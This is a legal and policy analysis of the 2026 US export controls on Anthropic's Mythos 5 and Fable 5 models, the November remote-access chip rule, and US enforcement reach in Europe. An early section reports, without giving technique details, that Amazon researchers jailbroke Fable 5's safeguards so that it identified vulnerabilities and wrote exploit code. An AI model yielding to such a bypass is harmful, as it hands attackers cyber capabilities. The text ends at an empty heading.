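Lutnick cited two legal provisions but did not say what danger he had in mind or why these models in particular posed it.

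### What officials and Anthropic said about the reasons

The explanations for the ban come from public statements and press reports. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House.

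David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. In his account, the jailbreak was close to handing out a cyber weapon, and the export control was a last resort. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

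Anthropic described a much smaller problem, in which the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

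That test is hard for the government to answer. If Haiku can do it, then withholding Fable from foreigners doesn't keep that ability from them. The officials' best reply is that their concern went beyond the particular bugs. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of filters. Someone had got past the filters within three days, and an official with no time to study the details might reasonably have worried about what the next person would get out of it. But that worry was a reason to look more closely before cutting off hundreds of millions of users. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that the NSA took no part in the decision and that some of the officials involved later thought the document that had alarmed them was misleading.

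### From shutdown to release

Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the controls. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent him twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked, among other things, whether the department had tested competing models against the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

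Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He could change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A German engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 again at an approved American power company, but not at a German one. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

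According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), on the same day another American developer released its newest models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. Press reports identified the developer as OpenAI and the model as GPT-5.6.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. He said BIS had evaluated the diversion risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. It had also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside computing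 power for joint research.

These promises cover much of what Executive Order 14409 had invited companies to do. It is unclear how much they influenced the decision, since Lutnick published no criteria for it. According to MeriTalk, a Congressional Research Service report of 31 July notes that some analysts found the reversal opaque.

### The letter's two legal grounds

Export controls are usually published rules, but BIS can also send a company a confidential "is-informed" letter telling it that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement binds the company immediately, without any public comment. BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China. They usually concern particular customers and often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters suit cases where a shipment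 is about to leave and a published rule would take months. BIS does not seem to have used one before to cover every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick relied first on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Under the Act, one way to impose such a control is to inform a person that a licence is required. However, the Act provides for these controls on technologies that several departments have identified together, after a period for public comment. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

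Lutnick also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a "military-intelligence end use" or with a military-intelligence agency in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This provision has no comparable process, but its list of countries does not include France or Canada.

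In July the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. He distinguished is-informed letters from licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review (S&P Global, 2026). That may be a fair description of section 744.22(b), but it is a poor answer on section 4817, under which a technology becomes eligible for control through the joint work of several departments. The Commerce Department thus appears to have relied on section 4817 for worldwide reach and on section 744.22(b) for freedom from procedure.

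The government could defend the worldwide scope by pointing to diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account in Lisbon under a false name without Anthropic knowing. BIS makes the same argument about chip sales to Thailand. CEPA, a Washington think tank, mentions reports that China had already got access to Mythos. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' offensive abilities give the finding some factual basis, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever the country or use, "without precedent". Diversion is a good reason to distrust anonymous accounts, but it does not explain why Anthropic needed a licence to serve the UK's AI Security Institute, whose identity was never in doubt.

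### Is answering a foreigner's prompt an export?

Both provisions apply only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. When a lawyer in Lyon uses Fable 5 on a server in Virginia to summarise a contract, the summary leaves the United States, but the weights and the program do not. To call this an export of the model, BIS has to say either that access to the model amounts to sending it abroad or that the summary contains enough of the model to count as an export of it.

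A different test applies to foreigners inside the United States. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and a chatbot user sees neither. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 BIS rule, in which the agency explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The cloud advisory opinions of 2009 to 2014 support the same conclusion and were still on the agency's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

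The government has two good arguments, and the more familiar one concerns distillation. A rival can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the original's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this, so it could hardly dismiss the danger. The government's argument is that if a competitor can rebuild much of the model from enough answers, giving it access means gradually giving it the model.

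The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to recovering source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can barely read. An engineer can sometimes do this with a lot of effort. The EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports, so a company in California may give a compiled program to a Chinese employee without making a deemed export. The essay argues that if this kind of extraction does not count as a release, distillation should not either.

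The comparison with object code works better for foreign users in the United States than for users in Europe, because the exclusion covers only deemed exports, and sending object code to France is an ordinary export. For users in Europe, the better objection to the distillation argument is that a laboratory needs a vast number of answers to copy Fable 5, far more than a lawyer would get by asking about one contract. The risk might justify limits on heavy automated use, or checks on the customers behind it, but it is a weak reason to treat every user's first question as an export.

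Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests the other argument, that the answers themselves may be controlled technology. The Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Suppose Fable 5 explains to someone in Minsk how to build a controlled tool for breaking into computer networks. BIS would control the same explanation in an engineer's email, and it is hard to see why it should matter that a model wrote it. This is probably the government's strongest argument, because an identifiable piece of information actually crosses the border.

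It covers very few answers, though, and would not cover a summary of a French contract. Lutnick applied the licence requirement to the models and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. To justify banning all answers because some are dangerous, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The legal argument therefore depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

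The order was easier to justify for employees who worked directly with the weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run a copy of the model, so giving the weights to a foreign engineer looks much more like a release of technology. But as Rozenshtein points out, such a control may exclude some of the people a company needs to repair its safeguards.

Critics of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, arguing that the House would not have voted to give BIS power over remote use if BIS already had it. The argument has some force, though Congress sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt. The Harvard essay offers Anthropic a further defence, an exception in the EAR for widely disseminated software, but this looks weaker. Anthropic let people use Fable 5 without giving them a copy, and it would struggle to argue both that it released nothing to its users and that it published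 the model.

A judge who reached the question would probably find that the order went too far as applied to ordinary users, at least on the reasons Lutnick gave. BIS could make a future order easier to defend by identifying the technical characteristics that worry it and publishing a temporary control for all developers, as Mayer Brown suggests. That would give companies a common standard and might fix the procedural problems, but the agency would still need to explain what a customer in Lyon receives.

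### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It is based in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying its competitors would not wait while it went without the model.

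Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said that it would seek an injunction in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), Legion claims that the government went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act allow. The emergency powers law, on which most US financial sanctions rest, does not let the president restrict "informational materials", and Legion says that a model's answers qualify. But Lutnick did not rely on that law. The Administrative Procedure Act may not help Legion much either, given the exemption for export-control decisions. Legion's best claim is that the order falls outside Lutnick's export powers because what it restricts is not an export.

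The court may never rule on the merits of Legion's suit. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and American judges normally dismiss a case when the conduct it challenges has ended. They make an exception if the defendant stopped voluntarily and could easily start again. Legion could point out that Lutnick reserved the right, in his letter of 26 June, to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. No ruling had been reported as of 9 December 2026.

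Kessler's testimony would also help Legion on this point. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. HSF Kramer had already put "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the framework, and Kessler's answer makes that skepticism hard to dispute.

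### Was it a switch held over Europe?

Many European politicians saw the ban as a reason to depend less on American technology. The European Commission had just presented a plan to reduce Europe's reliance on American clouds, chips and models. By 14 June it was warning that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026), and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the affair further underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Aura Salla, a former Meta employee who is among the members of the European Parliament friendliest to technology companies, said that Europe "cannot keep building its tech stack on access that can be switched off".

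The reaction was strongest in France, where a presidential campaign was approaching. Jordan Bardella on the far right urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left spoke of a digital colony of the United States. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative former interior minister, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the ban a clear case of a kill switch.

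G7 leaders met in France a few days after the shutdown. Lutnick, who had come with Trump, offered "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models, but this did not fully reassure governments that had just seen how he could withdraw it. A presidential memorandum of 5 June made the episode more awkward. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Trump had used it to tell his security agencies to make sure no supplier could disable an AI system on which American forces depended. A week later, his administration made Anthropic cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find vulnerabilities in their critical systems.

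Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks the accusation of a kill switch is mistaken and that the order was a safety measure, perhaps a bad one, in the wrong legal form. The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans, and seems to have been content when that happened. It then turned to export controls because it had no other law that worked quickly. The emergency powers law requires a declared emergency with a largely foreign source. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government make companies produce things, and no American agency can recall an AI model as the Food and Drug Administration can act against a dangerous medicine. Export law was available that afternoon, and it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners whatever the official's reason for using it.

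Some evidence suggests a third motive, which was to punish Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, found that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. Her ruling concerned a different department and a different decision from the June order, and the government's request to OpenAI suggests that officials had concerns about more than one company. But officials sent Anthropic a letter threatening prosecution, while they only made a request to OpenAI. A grudge may help to explain why they escalated so fast,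 but it would not mean that Europe was the target.

Christakis is probably right about 12 June. His explanation fits the second letter less well, because by 26 June Lutnick was no longer acting in a hurry with the only tool he had. He could choose who got Mythos 5 back, and the organisations on his list were American. Hospitals and banks in Europe had the same reasons to want it, and Anthropic had international partners for this work. Governments ordinarily put their own power grids first, and four days later the distinction no longer mattered. Still, the list shows that officials ranked American claims above foreign ones once they could choose.

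Americans lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company can sort users by nationality the next time it receives such a letter, it could cut off Europeans without cutting off Americans.

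## When does a data centre in Europe need US permission to serve a customer?

A data centre in Europe needs a US licence if it uses advanced American-designed chips to supply a lot of computing power to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to that company's European subsidiary. The requirement is in section 744.24 of the EAR, which BIS added on 19 November 2026 as the main part of its remote-access rule. Most European data centres will probably never need to apply for one, because their customers come from elsewhere or rent too little, but they need to know their customers well enough to be sure.

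In June the Commerce Department tried to control a model directly, but it was hard to identify anything a user in Lyon received that counted as an export. The remote-access rule avoids this problem by controlling the chips. Someone has to ship them to the data centre, resell them or put them to a new use, and the EAR already covered all three.

### Which chips and which customers

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers the advanced chips in entry 3A090 of the control list and the computers in entry 4A090 that contain them. It also covers equally powerful products that BIS lists elsewhere, usually because they contain encryption, and the related software and technology. High-bandwidth memory is the only part of 3A090 it excludes. Even Nvidia's A100 chip from 2020 is just above the main performance threshold for 3A090, so the rule covers nearly any Nvidia chip that a cloud company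 would now buy to train large models.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026), the published text of the rule, applies to foreign data centres "wherever located", but only when the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. D:5 has more than 20 members, including China, Iran, Libya and North Korea, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as restricting shipments to data centres in arms-embargoed countries, which confuses the data centre's location with the customer's.

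The nationality of the people using the chips no longer matters, as it did in June. A Chinese engineer at Siemens in Munich can use as many chips as Siemens will pay for, but the Munich office of a Chinese company is a covered customer even if the engineer there is German. Some old European companies probably count as Chinese for this purpose. Volvo Cars has its head office in Gothenburg, but Geely, a group based in Hangzhou, owns most of its shares. If BIS regards a majority owner as the ultimate parent, a French data centre might need a licence to help Volvo train driver-assistance software.

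The rule also covers "direct or indirect" access, and computing power supplied "to or for" the customer, so a Chinese group cannot avoid it by renting through a Czech reseller. Even if a Chinese company rents no chips, the same wording might cover a European developer that keeps hundreds of chips busy answering that company's questions, though few customers use a model that much.

### Whose knowledge counts

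Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, knowing that the data centre will use them for such a customer, must get the licence. This is usually the seller, such as a server maker or distributor. As elsewhere in the EAR, a seller cannot avoid liability by declining to ask. BIS says that data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must do "robust due diligence on their customers", including checking for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. A European operator should therefore expect questions about its own customers before it takes delivery, even if none of them is Chinese.

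A licence can also become necessary after the chips are delivered, because under the remote-access rule a change of customers can count as an in-country transfer even though no chip moves. If a data centre in Marseille has served only French banks and then starts supplying a large amount of computing power to a Chinese group, the owner, the operator or "other party making the transfer" needs a licence. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original sale.

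A takeover could probably have the same effect. Suppose a Dutch company rents 1,000 chips and a Chinese group buys the company halfway through the contract. The same staff keep using the same machines, but the data centre is now supplying a company whose ultimate parent is in China.

It may be unclear who should apply for the licence, because one company often owns the building, another owns the chips and a third sells the cloud service. The phrase "other party making the transfer" does not identify which of them must apply, so they would benefit from settling this in their contracts.

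An operator cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a larger European machine. Suppose a French company builds a €100 million computing system that contains €20 million of controlled American chips. The American share is 20%, below the usual de minimis limit of 25%, but Morrison Foerster explains that the new control still applies to the chips inside the system. Reexporters and transferors may not rely on the de minimis rule once anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of a forbidden use.

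### How much computing power is "significant"

The rule applies when the access exceeds 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. The table shows roughly how many chips a customer can use before reaching the limit.

| Nvidia chip | Year announced | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | about 5,000 | about 2,400 |
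| H100 | 2022 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 36,000 | about 330 |

Nvidia also sells chips of the B200's generation in racks of 72. It takes five of these racks, which fit along one wall, to exceed the threshold. In 2020, that much computing power would have filled a hall. Unless BIS raises the threshold, each new generation of chips will bring smaller installations under the rule.

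TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental doesn't affect it. A customer who rents 800 H100s for a weekend is above the threshold, while one who rents 700 for five years is below it.

Operators must add up the computing power they supply from "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. If a Chinese-owned customer rents 400 H100s in Paris and 400 in Frankfurt from the same provider, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.6 million and the provider needs a licence. Large cloud companies routinely move work between sites, so many will probably have to count several data centres as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve covered customers from the rest.

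BIS is less clear about whether it counts each customer separately or adds all covered customers together. Suppose two unrelated Chinese-owned companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in one place to significant computing power for "an entity", which suggests that neither rental needs a licence. Elsewhere it refers to "companies", which suggests that both do. The law firms' summaries differ in the same way, with Morrison Foerster writing "companies" and Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, writing "an entity".

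Counting each customer separately fits the rule's purpose better, because two competitors with 400 chips each are unlikely to train a model together. Adding their chips together would make it harder for a corporate group to divide its order among subsidiaries, but BIS could also prevent that by counting all companies with the same parent as one customer. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator should add together the chips of all its covered customers.

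### Exceptions and the February deadline

The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which video plays next. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters a great deal to Chinese shopping and social media companies, which use enormous computing power for recommendations. It may be awkward for the cloud operators that host them, because the same chips can also train a language model. Operators normally avoid looking at what their customers run, but one that relies on this exception needs some way of knowing what the chips are used for.

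A conditional 30-day exception protects certain shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect.

The United States has a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from it if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not cover an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt that rents thousands of chips to a Chinese group. But it does put European cloud companies at a disadvantage in those five countries. A French company that wants to open a data centre in Singapore needs a licence for its chips, while an American competitor that files the reports does not.

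Data centres that already supplied a significant amount of computing power to covered companies before the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. An application still pending on that date may not be enough. BIS reviews applications case by case and has not announced a presumption of denial.

Under section 744.24, operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". This is a strange sanction for breaking a licence rule, which normally brings fines or prosecution. BIS may have chosen it because a data centre that continues an old contract hasn't exported, reexported or transferred anything since the rule took effect. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes what many people see as a gap in the agency's authority over cloud computing. That gap probably remains widest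 for old contracts, but BIS can still make it hard for the operator to get its next chips.

### A speed and a total

BIS's 12,000,000 TPP is a speed and the AI Act's 10^25 operations are a total for one model, so the two can be compared by calculating how long chips at that speed would take to reach the total. Dividing 12,000,000 TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40% utilisation, the chips do 3 × 10^17 operations a second and take about 33 million seconds, or nearly 13 months, to reach 10^25. The result is the same for 760 H100s as for 330 B200s, since both groups have the same aggregate TPP. If the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, the chips can do about twice as many operations a second. The AI Act counts operations without adjusting for bit length, so the developer would reach its threshold in a little over six months.

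A customer can therefore exceed either threshold without exceeding the other. A customer renting 5,000 H100s for five weeks has more than six times the capacity that BIS allows without a licence, but will perform only about 6 × 10^24 operations. Someone who rents 700 for 15 months stays within BIS's limit but can train a model that the AI Act presumes to carry systemic risk.

BIS briefly had a threshold based on training compute, as the EU does. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS never enforced the entry, and the November rule removed it. A Chinese group that trains a model in Europe with a licence, or with too few chips to need one, therefore no longer has to consider a special US control on model weights before sending the weights to China.

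### A Chinese-owned customer in Dublin

A hypothetical French cloud company bought 4,000 H100s from a distributor in 2024 and runs them in Marseille. In January 2027, a software company in Dublin asks to rent 1,000 of them for a year to train a language model that it will sell to European businesses. The Dublin company has Irish managers and pays Irish taxes, but its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

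Under the EAR, the French company needs a licence before it starts the service because the chips are in entry 3A090, the customer's ultimate parent is in China, 1,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million, and a language model is not a recommender system. The requirement applies even though the chips stay in Marseille and no American takes part. The French company is putting its chips to a new use, so it has to apply to BIS itself. If BIS refuses, the company can decline the contract or offer fewer chips. It could offer 700 H100s, with a total TPP of about 11.1 million, without a licence if it supplies no other covered customer.

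The limit is less strict than the rules on buying chips. The Dublin company can rent 700 H100s without anyone applying for a licence, but the headquarters requirement of 2023 means a seller would need a licence to sell it even one.

If the French company has to buy more chips to serve this customer, its supplier will also need a licence, provided the supplier knows about the plan. The supplier would know if the company answered its questions honestly.

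The AI Act requires nothing of the French company. The Dublin company will have the duties of a provider when it puts its model on the EU market, and its parent's location in Shenzhen does not change them. If it uses all 1,000 chips for one training run at 40% utilisation, it will reach the threshold of 10^25 operations after about ten months. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will reach the threshold, so if it plans the run in advance, it may have to notify before training is far along. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation probably does not require a licence, because the customer is in the Union and receives only processing time.

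Small changes to the contract produce different results. The next table assumes H100s at 40% utilisation and, except in the last row, a single training run for a general-purpose model that the customer sells in the EU. It also assumes the operator has no other covered customers.

| Customer and contract | US licence for the service | Presumed systemic risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned, 1,000 chips for 12 months | Yes | Yes |
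| Chinese-owned, 700 chips for 15 months | No | Yes |
| Chinese-owned, 5,000 chips for 5 weeks | Yes | No |
| Irish-owned, 1,000 chips for 12 months | No | Yes |
| Chinese-owned, 1,000 chips for 12 months, only for an online shop's product recommendations | No | No |

If the Dublin company sends the finished model to Shenzhen and never offers or uses it in Europe, it will probably have no duties as a provider under the AI Act. American officials would worry most about that case, because they would have no way of knowing what the parent did with the model.

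### What the operator must find out

The French company has to trace the customer's ownership to its ultimate parent company. The Irish company register might show that a Dutch holding company owns the shares, and the Dutch register might lead to a company in the Cayman Islands. Many large Chinese technology groups, including Alibaba and Tencent, are incorporated there. An operator that checked only the place of incorporation would miss them, but the rule is based on where a company has its headquarters. This test is useful against shell companies but vague in other cases. A group that has moved its head office from Beijing to Singapore, while its founders and most of its engineers remain in Beijing, could reasonably name either city as its headquarters.

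BIS's instruction to investigate "ownership or control" is broader than the licence test. A Paris company with a 30% Chinese shareholder may have no Chinese parent, but the operator has to look into the shareholder before concluding that. It would want to know about any voting agreements and who appoints the board.

The operator must also ask who will really use the chips, how many they will use at its other sites and, if the customer relies on the recommender exception, what they will run. Because the answers can change during the contract, a sensible operator would require customers to report a change of owner and to get its consent before subletting. It would also want the right to suspend the service while it applies for a licence.

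An earlier BIS rule suggests what records the agency may want. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100. Applicants must list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The buyer must also have rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. The rule does not bind a data centre in Marseille, but an operator that kept such a list could answer most of BIS's likely questions.

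Ownership records often contain people's names and addresses, so the operator also has to consider European data-protection law. A small operator can avoid much of this work if all its linked data centres together have fewer than about 750 H100s, or the equivalent, because no customer can then exceed the threshold.

### Why the government wanted the rule

BIS presents the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". Chinese groups already needed a licence to obtain these chips for their foreign subsidiaries, and the agency saw no reason to let them rent the same chips abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies seeking to avoid controls on chip shipments. BIS fears that such companies could use the chips to train or run models that help to develop weapons, spy on foreign networks,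 steal algorithms or spread disinformation.

This is a good argument for treating rented chips like purchased ones, but it does not explain why the threshold is 12,000,000 TPP. A cluster of that size would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, which is too slow to train a frontier model on its own. It could adapt an existing model or run one for many users, and BIS says it is concerned about running models as well as training them. A low threshold also limits how much computing power a group can get without permission by renting from several unconnected providers. But it covers much ordinary commercial work, such as a carmaker's, that has little to do with weapons.

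The January policy on the H200 makes the government's position look less consistent. The Institute says the policy increases the number of advanced chips in China and makes enforcement harder. If BIS may approve an H200 for a data centre in China, it is harder to argue that a Chinese subsidiary in Dublin must not rent one from a French company that can switch it off. The government's best reply is that both now go through a licence review, which rentals abroad previously did not.

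### Who wrote it, what it says about the past and what it costs

BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. Agencies often consult each other on export rules, but they do not usually issue a rule and credit another body with writing it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This does not make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it under its own statutory powers. The practical worry is that BIS's staff may have to interpret words they did not choose when European operators ask what a linked data centre is and how to count customers.

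Morrison Foerster objects more to the rule's assertions about earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely, which it calls "significant but contestable". Operators have a strong defence if BIS treats an ordinary cloud rental from 2025 as a violation. The agency said in 2009 that supplying computing power was not subject to the EAR, and Wiley concludes that US export controls did not bar such services before November 2026. The defence is weaker if a data centre bought chips specifically for one Chinese tenant and gave it exclusive use of them for years. BIS could argue that the tenant was the real recipient and that the sale needed a licence under the headquarters requirement, which Hogan Lovells traces back to November 2023.

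The May 2026 guidance let legitimate operators keep using their chips for the time being. But it also pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig thinks may signal closer attention to enforcement. An operator that applies for a licence by February will have to describe its existing service to the agency that might later call that service unlawful, so it should probably take legal advice before applying.

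The compliance cost is hard to estimate. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises the issue and also questions whether the government has the capacity to enforce the rule. Much of the cost will fall on companies that never need a licence, because they have to investigate their customers to find out whether they need one. The largest providers can spread that expense over thousands of customers, and many already screen for sanctions. A medium-sized European provider with 2,000 chips has to ask much the same questions with a far smaller legal department, so it may avoid the work by turning away Chinese-owned customers, even those that want only 50 chips.

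In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another US think tank, reported that foreign governments and industry groups were resisting the Remote Access Security Act because it would give Washington sweeping power over a service that crosses borders. The rule that followed in November is narrower, since it applies to certain customers above a threshold. But according to Johnson, the Commerce Department relied on its 2018 statute to issue all 132 pages without prior notice or comment, so those governments had no chance to object before the rule took effect.

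### What is still open to comment

BIS is accepting comments on the rule's "revisions and additions" until 19 January 2027, under docket number BIS-2026-0628 on the US government's regulations website. European companies and governments can comment. BIS publishes the comments, but a company can mark business secrets as confidential if it also supplies a public version.

Everything new in section 744.24 is open for comment, including the recommender exception, the rules for later changes of customer and the deadline for existing services. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the way operators must add up linked data centres as key issues for comment. European companies could ask BIS to clarify whether it counts each customer separately, to define "headquarters" and to raise the threshold as chips get faster. They could also ask for an exemption for European-run companies with Chinese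 owners, or for the terms that American companies get in Singapore and Brazil, though BIS has less reason to grant those.

The rule remains in force while BIS reviews the comments. Existing services will need licences just 29 days after the comment period closes, so operators will probably have to decide how to count their customers before BIS responds.

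## Can the United States enforce its rules in Europe, and can the EU resist?

The United States can usually make European companies follow its export controls, because few of them could manage without American chips, software and bank loans. BIS has no police powers in Europe and cannot inspect a data centre there without permission. The EU has laws against foreign pressure, but the best known doesn't cover the EAR, and the most powerful would require a majority of governments to agree to confront the United States, Europe's main supplier.

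### Fines and prosecutions

BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority. For a criminal case, the Justice Department has to indict the suspects and have them extradited, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The maximum civil fine per violation is the higher of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, which was about $374,000 in 2025. Suppose a French operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese-owned customer for a year without the required licence, at $2 per chip per hour. The contract is worth about $17.5 million, so BIS could fine the operator up to $35 million if it treated the whole contract as one transaction.

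European courts do not normally collect another government's penalties, so a company with no money or business in the United States could leave a US penalty unpaid. Hardly any buyer of frontier chips could do this in practice, though, because BIS can make payment a condition of buying American technology again.

Anyone who wilfully breaks the EAR faces up to 20 years in prison. Germany does not extradite its own citizens to countries outside the EU. Extradition treaties also generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and reselling old servers from Munich to Bangkok might break only American law. A suspect protected by these rules in Germany still risks arrest when travelling. Cypriot police arrested Arthur Petrov, a Russian-German citizen, in 2023 at Washington's request, and Cyprus extradited him the next year to face charges over supplying microelectronics to Russia.

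### Cutting off the supply

BIS's most effective penalty is to take away a company's export privileges. Under a denial order, nobody in any country may supply the company with items subject to the EAR or help it obtain them. BIS can issue a renewable 180-day order without hearing the company first if it believes a violation is imminent. The Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE, which depended on American chips, stopped its main operations within weeks of receiving a denial order in April 2018. It paid a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow to have the order lifted.

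A committee of officials from several US departments can add a company to the Entity List even if the company has committed no violation. The committee needs only specific facts that give it reasonable cause to believe that the company is involved, or might become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers then need a licence to provide the company with the items specified in the listing, often everything subject to the EAR. The committee adds a company by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one. BIS has listed companies in Germany, the Netherlands and other EU countries, many of them for supplying Russia or Iran.

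American suppliers often act before BIS does. Their contracts usually let them suspend deliveries and technical support if they suspect a breach, and they may be liable themselves if they carry on. Banks face similar risks. The EAR forbid anyone to finance a transaction they know involves a violation, and European banks remember that BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for breaking US financial sanctions. In May 2018 the French oil company Total said that the threat of sanctions might drive it out of an Iranian gas project because American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing operations.

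### Fokker Services

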